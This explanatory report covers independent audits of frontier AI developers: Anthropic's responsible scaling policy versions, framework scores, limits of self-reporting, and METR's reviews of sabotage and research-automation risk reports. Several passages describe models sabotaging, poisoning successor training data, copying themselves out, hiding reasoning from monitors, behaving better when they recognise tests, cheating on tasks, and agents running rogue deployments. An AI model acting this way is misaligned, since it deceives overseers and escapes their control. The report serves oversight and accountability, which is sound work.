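# Independent Audits of AI Developers' Safety Claims, and How They Could Shape Binding Rules

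## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an examination by an outside body, which checks the developer's claims about the safety of its models and judges its systems and practices against a stated standard. The auditor uses material the public cannot see, such as test logs, internal risk assessments and versions of a model without its safeguards. Independent auditors already examine company accounts, aircraft makers and food suppliers in roughly this way. But the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly test their own models, report on their own compliance with safety policies they wrote, and decide which outsiders may examine their systems.

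### Developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, though definitions of that level vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art, so its threshold rises as the best models improve. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses criteria that are easier to measure. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that matched last year's best model without exceeding 10²⁶ operations would therefore meet the paper's definition but not the Illinois one.

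A safety evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The simplest evaluations are sets of exam questions, which measure what a model knows, but not what a person could do with its help. To measure that, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run controlled trials of this kind, giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

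A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Typically the developer names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had a framework in May 2025, and describes the main purpose of these frameworks as keeping risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and people often use that name loosely for all safety frameworks.

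A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's properties, the tests the developer ran and the risks it found. Some developers use a different name. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes this information in a longer engineering document. Its safety chapter covers biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, and lists tests by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular.

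A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. The developer has to state a conclusion and show the reasoning behind it, so outsiders can dispute the argument. A system card, by contrast, can list many test scores and leave readers to interpret them.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a developer claims in a system card that its model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. An outsider could check this claim in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

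An evaluator would test the model, roughly as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working lab to attempt five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests turned off, while the rest had the internet without AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

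Too few people finished for this result to settle the claim, though it appears to support it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, still with wide uncertainty, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

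A different measure gives a much more worrying result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Both results can be right, because answering questions is easier than keeping cells alive. Both studies used models from 2025, so neither settles what current ones can do.

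The word "materially" also has no precise meaning until someone sets a numerical threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial with 527 red teams (groups who play the attacker) that judged chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks against a threshold. The overall results fell below it, with biology the least concern, but the radiological risk was slightly above it. The same overall results could have exceeded a stricter threshold. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

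Verification is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim is true. The developer's sentence rests on smaller claims about how many people took part in its trial, whether the team fixed the definition of success before seeing the results, whether the trial used the same model that customers now use, and whether an earlier trial with a worse result went unreported. A verifier can check these from logs and interviews without recruiting any novices. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. Verification cannot make a vague claim precise, so a verifier could check "We found no significant difference among 153 people" against the files, but not "cannot materially help."

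An audit includes both activities and covers more of the company. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor checking the bioweapon claim would therefore examine the company as well as the model. They would ask whether a thief could copy the model and strip out its safeguards, whether staff use a less guarded version internally, whether an update since the trial has changed the model's behaviour, and whether managers overruled anyone who objected to the release. The company could be careless on all of these points even if the trial result were accurate.

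The reference to standards matters because developers choose their own claims. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit is worth little if it confirms only that a company thought about safety before release. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit justifies. Their definition is an advocate's, since Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, co-founded the think tank AVERI to make such audits universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he names an AI insurance business and some current and former employees of frontier companies among its funders. But the definition is clear and demanding, and much existing outside testing does not meet it.

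### Inside and outside review

A developer's own staff could do all of this work, and in some respects do it better, because they know the systems and don't need permission to examine them. But they also have something to lose if they report problems. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink in close-knit teams and pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They also do not consider an internal audit department independent enough to give credible assurance on its own, even when it is separate from the product teams.

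An outside firm may take part in a developer's safety testing without checking the developer's claims. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers bring in third parties partly to see whether safety conclusions hold up under another method, and partly to supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing. The Forum says that supplying expertise or staff is less about evaluating claims. When a system card names an outside firm, readers need to know which kind of work the firm did.

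Outside reviewers also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. They still favour outside reviews, and think vetting reviewers and monitoring what they read would reduce much of the risk.

### Compliance and substance

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what its own framework or a law requires. In a substantive audit, the auditor judges whether the safeguards keep risk acceptably low, regardless of what the framework requires. Homewood and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "compliance reviews" and "adequacy reviews". They prefer "review" to "audit" for voluntary exercises because audits tend to be more formal and provide more assurance.

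A developer can pass one and fail the other. For example, a developer's framework might say that before each release it will run a trial with novices, and that it will add safeguards only if the group with the model does significantly better than the group with only the internet. The developer recruits twenty people. One of the ten with only the internet succeeds at the task, and four of the ten with the model do. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples), which is well above the conventional 5% cut-off. The developer therefore releases the model without adding safeguards.

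A compliance auditor would find that the developer ran the trial, did the arithmetic correctly and followed its rule. A substantive auditor would notice that successes quadrupled. With groups this small, successes had to rise from one to six before the rule had any effect, so the trial gave the developer almost no grounds for calling the risk low. Conversely, a company with strong safeguards can fail a compliance audit because it neglected the paperwork its framework requires.

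Compliance audits still have value. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and a company may cut fewer corners if it can trust that its rivals are keeping their promises. Compliance audits are also easier to carry out, because the standard is already written down. A substantive auditor must defend a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no detailed, generally accepted criteria for such judgements exist yet.

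### The parts of an audit right

Even a skilled auditor can examine only what someone is required or willing to show. An audit right is an enforceable right to examine a developer. Under access by invitation, the developer grants access and can withdraw it. Six features describe either arrangement.

| Part | Audit right | Access by invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | A regulator, or an auditor with a legal or contractual mandate | Nobody; the developer picks a guest |
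| What the auditor may examine | Whatever the law or contract covers, which can include unreleased models and company records | Whatever the developer offers, often one model |
| What triggers it | A date, a release or an incident | The developer's request |
| What access it carries | Enough to reach a conclusion, under security rules | What the developer agrees to, and for as long as it agrees |
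| Who receives the findings | Recipients fixed in advance, such as the board, a regulator and the public | The developer, and others if it consents |
| What happens on refusal | A penalty or an adverse finding | Usually nothing |

A law can require a developer to undergo an audit and still let it hire the auditor, as the Illinois act does. An auditor invited to test only the released model would learn little about the version without safeguards that staff use internally. For the bioweapon claim, that internal version is the one that shows how severe the harm could be.

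An audit's timing affects what its findings can change. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic review of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and continuous monitoring of behaviour that can shift within days. An invited reviewer comes when it suits the developer, which may be too late to affect a launch. Developers usually set the terms of access in custom contracts that outsiders rarely see, and they have considerable influence over what the reviewer publishes. Sometimes the public does not learn who the reviewer was.

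Audits and invited reviews differ most when a company refuses to provide evidence. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need may qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and readers of the accounts take notice. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to treat withholding access without good reason as evidence against the company, with a fair process for settling disputes. An invited reviewer can quit, but the contract may forbid them from telling anyone else why.

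AI developers can promise to be audited without giving anyone a right to audit them, as a recent pledge shows. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its safety controls work, and to have the reports sent to a committee of its board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency, named auditors or detailed standards for what they must test. The accord would therefore give nobody the power to object if a company showed its auditor very little.

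The signatories said it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Illinois has already become the first American state to require independent audits of large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Binding rules may be replacing voluntary commitments, or simply adding to them. Brundage and colleagues expect early independent reviews to influence what the rules say. They think early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure act as "soft law" and shape what formal oversight can later demand. The access that a reviewer negotiates today might become the minimum in a future statute, or the most that developers are prepared to accept.

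## What can a developer's own safety policy prove?

A safety framework is public, so anyone can read what a developer has promised. Checking whether the developer keeps its promises is harder, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a good test of what such a document can prove, because it was the first of its kind and Anthropic publishes its versions online with a log of changes.

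### From conditional promises to public goals

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, around if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

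Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, although Williams and Freund think it gave that impression and failed to correct it.

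In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The company dropped the language that implied a pause and stopped setting out safeguards several levels ahead. It also turned its most demanding security goal, protection against theft by state-level attackers, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests.

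Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every relevant competitor can already make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards before it proceeds. But it expects often to know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition applies.

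In exchange, Anthropic added three things. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models that only its own staff use. And it accepts external review of those reports in certain circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the sequence:

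| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments tied to AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A written argument replaces fixed tests; the interval between full assessments grows from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new weapons threshold; the threshold for automating AI research splits in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
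| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; roadmap, risk reports and external review begin |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
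| 3.4 | July 2026 | A revised research threshold; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic explained the rewrite in the post that announced it, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its thresholds had proved vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the company thought it might be impossible to meet the higher safety levels alone. It could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but believed this would defeat their purpose. The policy itself, which has the same title as the post, also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections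 set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund's summary, he argues in part that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a reasonable argument for changing the policy, but it is also a reason for outsiders to be wary of any developer's statement that its model falls below a threshold when saying otherwise would seriously harm the developer's interests.

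Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any transparency. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would abandon under pressure. They value the risk reports and the roadmap, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked Anthropic to make more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

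The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reading the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so that everything depends on trust.

### When Anthropic must let a reviewer in

External review is the part of the new policy that could reduce this reliance on trust. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review only when a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and its public version must be "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy), chief executive, board or Trust can decide whether the redactions meet that standard. The Trust can also request a review of any report or part of one, and the results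 may stay private.

Anthropic could therefore publish a full report on its most powerful model, or a heavily redacted one on a model just below the threshold, without having to find a reviewer. A summary table in the policy lists external review at this threshold without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote, the table adds no commitments. However, the company says it will work towards making public reviews a regular practice, and it was already running pilots in February.

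Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and good reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

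Reviewers receive the risk report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Different reviewers may read different sections, as long as at least one of them reads each section. But the policy does not entitle them to test a model, read the logs behind the report or interview staff, and Anthropic expects to spend only "some time" answering follow-up questions. A reviewer could therefore find a gap in the report's argument but be unable to check the numbers in it.

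Anthropic asks reviewers to publish a written report within 30 days of receiving its risk report. They should address whether the risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how the company could reduce the risks further. They should also judge whether the redactions are justified and whether any of them affect a disagreement. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

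The timing of these reviews is weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers may receive it up to a week after that. By the time the reviewers publish, the company may already have acted on the report's conclusions. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

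Under a separate clause of its safety policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### How twelve frameworks score

Anthropic's commitments look strong next to those of its competitors, partly because theirs are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first released in December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with quotations and reasons, and two further researchers checked the scores for consistency.

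Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audit for promising annual audits of its compliance and outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75% for its annual review, losing marks because the review does not cover substance. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of whether it follows its framework. Cohere scored 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all scored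 zero on that criterion.

These scores measure companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might do more or less than it promises, and that a commitment to audits earns credit even if the company then picks a poor auditor. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), despite having promised to share evaluation results. They also disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework for G42, the company that tops the audit ranking. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 gives reviewers of risk reports much more freedom to publish, but keeps the same limit on the annual compliance review.

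### What self-reporting leaves out

Even if its framework scored 100%, a developer would still have control over what the public learns, because it writes the standard, can revise it, selects the evidence and judges its own compliance. Most of the documented cases below involve Anthropic, largely because it publishes more than its competitors.

Anthropic must consider an external review when a model meets the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic itself defines that threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a field that normally achieves a ninefold gain in a year would achieve an 81-fold gain at double the pace.

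Now suppose that human researchers alone had slowed to a threefold gain, and AI tools brought the total back up to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace of research, but only restored it to its earlier level. This would not cross the threshold under the July revision. Anthropic reasons that the trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch a dramatic acceleration. That is defensible, but an outside body worried about companies handing their research over to AI might have set a lower threshold.

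A developer can revise its own safety policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older, lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. The timing does not prove that one led to the other. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and explained its reasons for the wider rewrite. But readers could no longer use the old threshold as a warning sign.

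Other companies have explained their policy changes less. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its policy. Google DeepMind began letting itself justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Neither gave a clear reason, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

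A developer can leave out important evidence without meaning to. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It later discovered that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company then revised its February rating. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the new rating is low but not negligible.

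Clubic explains that the same internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the log of alerts, so no record revealed the problem. About 50,000 contractors had access, and many of the firms that recruited them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated bad actor. When Anthropic found the fault, it had another of its models search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197. Excluding those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate attack exercises left 62. Staff read these and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly malicious use. This is reassuring, but Anthropic ran the search, chose the sample and interpreted the results. The company itself concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it had not discovered.

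The disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour. Since version 3.0 of its policy, the company has promised to report notable departures from the safeguards it describes, and it did so here although this did some harm to its reputation. The blogger thezvi, who had doubted the new policy, admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong about the reports and credits the company with revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet.

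Outsiders have had less success getting information Anthropic had not chosen to share. In a letter to the company about three incidents involving its models, the Office of Rep. Casar and other members of Congress complained of its "unwillingness" to provide information they had requested. They also wanted a full timeline and the complete findings of an outside review that Anthropic had agreed to. Even a sympathetic reader of the published risk reports may lack the information they need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received extra non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion.

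In October 2024, Anthropic judged its own compliance after a year under its safety policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin it had promised. It concluded that all four posed minimal risk, then doubled the interval between evaluations and relaxed the safety margin requirement.

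The three-day delay was probably harmless, and a rule that forces rushed tests may be worth changing. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that misses some of what a model can do makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic believed this risk was also low, but readers had no independent evidence of that.

The roadmap raises the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declares the goal met in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic built the automated system that attacked the classifiers, chose the comparison and graded the result. It may well have met the goal, but a company in that position could also have claimed success without meeting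 it.

Anthropic has also tried using its own model as a critic. Before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to much of its internal chat, confidential documents and code, and asked it to review the section on misaligned models. Clubic reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model described the section as honest and broadly accurate, but one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. Few outside reviewers would get such wide access. But the company trained this reviewer, and the section was about whether the company could trust models like this one.

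### When a developer stops itself

Self-imposed rules can still have an effect. Anthropic says its ASL-3 requirements pushed it to build better classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered critics with a list of costly decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises the list, which includes very strict biological filtering and a delay to the company's Mythos model.

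OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer applying a rule against its commercial interests. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to requiring safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and paused some of its AI development for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that much of the work stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems.

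The letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar and other members of Congress cites OpenAI as an example. The company had quarantined the internal research model at the centre of an incident of its own, and had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards.

These decisions are better evidence of good faith than a favourable test result, because delays cost money and give rivals time to catch up. But a company that calls its model too dangerous to train further also advertises how capable the model is. The August pause came after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so OpenAI had reasons to tighten its security regardless of its framework, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack. OpenAI also called the framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously while it was still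 enforcing it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

Outsiders could not confirm from OpenAI's announcements alone that Astra had reached the Critical level. They also could not tell how much computing work stopped during the pause, or whether earlier models had come just as close to a threshold without any pause. To check these points, an auditor would need records of computer use, test results for both the models OpenAI released and those it held back, and the recommendations of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders are free to reject.

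## What have outside reviewers found when developers let them in?

Some developers have let outsiders examine the internal evidence needed to check claims like these. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, has done most of the best-documented reviews. It has usually agreed with the developer that the immediate risk was low, but has also found errors, disputed arguments and concluded that one public report understated what was happening inside the company.

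### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A model could, for example, poison its successor's training data or copy itself out of the company's control. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that the models were unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not hide their reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

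For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team of critics, and sample data from its own tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, then followed up on some of the answers.

One of METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors that text for signs of trouble. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to write harmless-looking text without behaving any better. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

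Anthropic answered many other objections. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three significant and nine minor, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But it thought Opus 4 might have picked up simple bad habits in training that it never needed to spell out in its written reasoning, and that it might recognise a test without showing it. Neither doubt changed METR's conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

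A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication. METR understood informally that the company would look only for leaked secrets, and Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic had also asked for public comment on its own redactions. METR judged them reasonable and persuaded the company to say more about the redacted evidence on how its models differed from one another.

The reviewers had few ways to catch a false answer. They wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but managed only one interview before publishing. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. They could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models, and they could not publish its checklist answers. In a comment on the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods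 would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version Anthropic shared on 11 February. The reviewers read five passages the company had cut from the public text and asked about more than two dozen points. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed it again in March.

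METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* omits two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, and METR had replied that they could also arise at other stages of training. METR still recommends reading the first review because it covers Anthropic's original report.

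Both reviews accept that the risk was very low but not negligible, while criticising the evidence. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios that might tempt a model to misbehave, and a model that recognises such a scenario may behave better than usual. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from its tests. The company's assessment had also missed some minor kinds of misbehaviour, so it might have missed worse ones. In its own tests, METR had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

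Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, which measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments contained errors nobody had found.

METR was also more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but reviewers can't have it before a model is released. METR recommended, among other things, that Anthropic expand monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

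This time Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had changed its training. Anthropic had let the reviewers say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the results were never published.

### A conclusion without enough support

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's wider February risk report. The section covered the danger that AI could automate research and development, including research into more powerful AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low.

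The argument began with AI research, which Anthropic treated as an early warning for other fields because it knows AI research best. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the model could not fully automate AI research, and the risk from automated research in general was therefore low. The model had already mastered most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show what the model could not do.

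METR thought AI research was probably a good early warning, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this instead of assuming it. It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it, for example if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

The survey was a weak basis for such a strong conclusion. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

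The result was also not unanimous at first. Three employees thought the model could probably do the job within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also worried that the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers, because the title named the safety level that the survey would help to rule in or out, and a table included questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

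In the original review, METR also made the significant objection that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people eventually put the chance below 50% and one did not say. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made the result sound slightly stronger.

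METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it removed them from its updated review. It kept its objections to the survey's design and the reasoning, and did not change its verdict. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of its evidence more accurate but would not strengthen the evidence.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A poor method that gives the right answer for one model may give the wrong answer for the next, and Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither its argument nor the review covered.

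Anthropic could again have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. But the work was slow. METR received the supporting material on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final drafts on 27 April.

### Four companies under one review

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine some of their internal work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a computer. It asked whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

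Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which made METR more independent than in its earlier work. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

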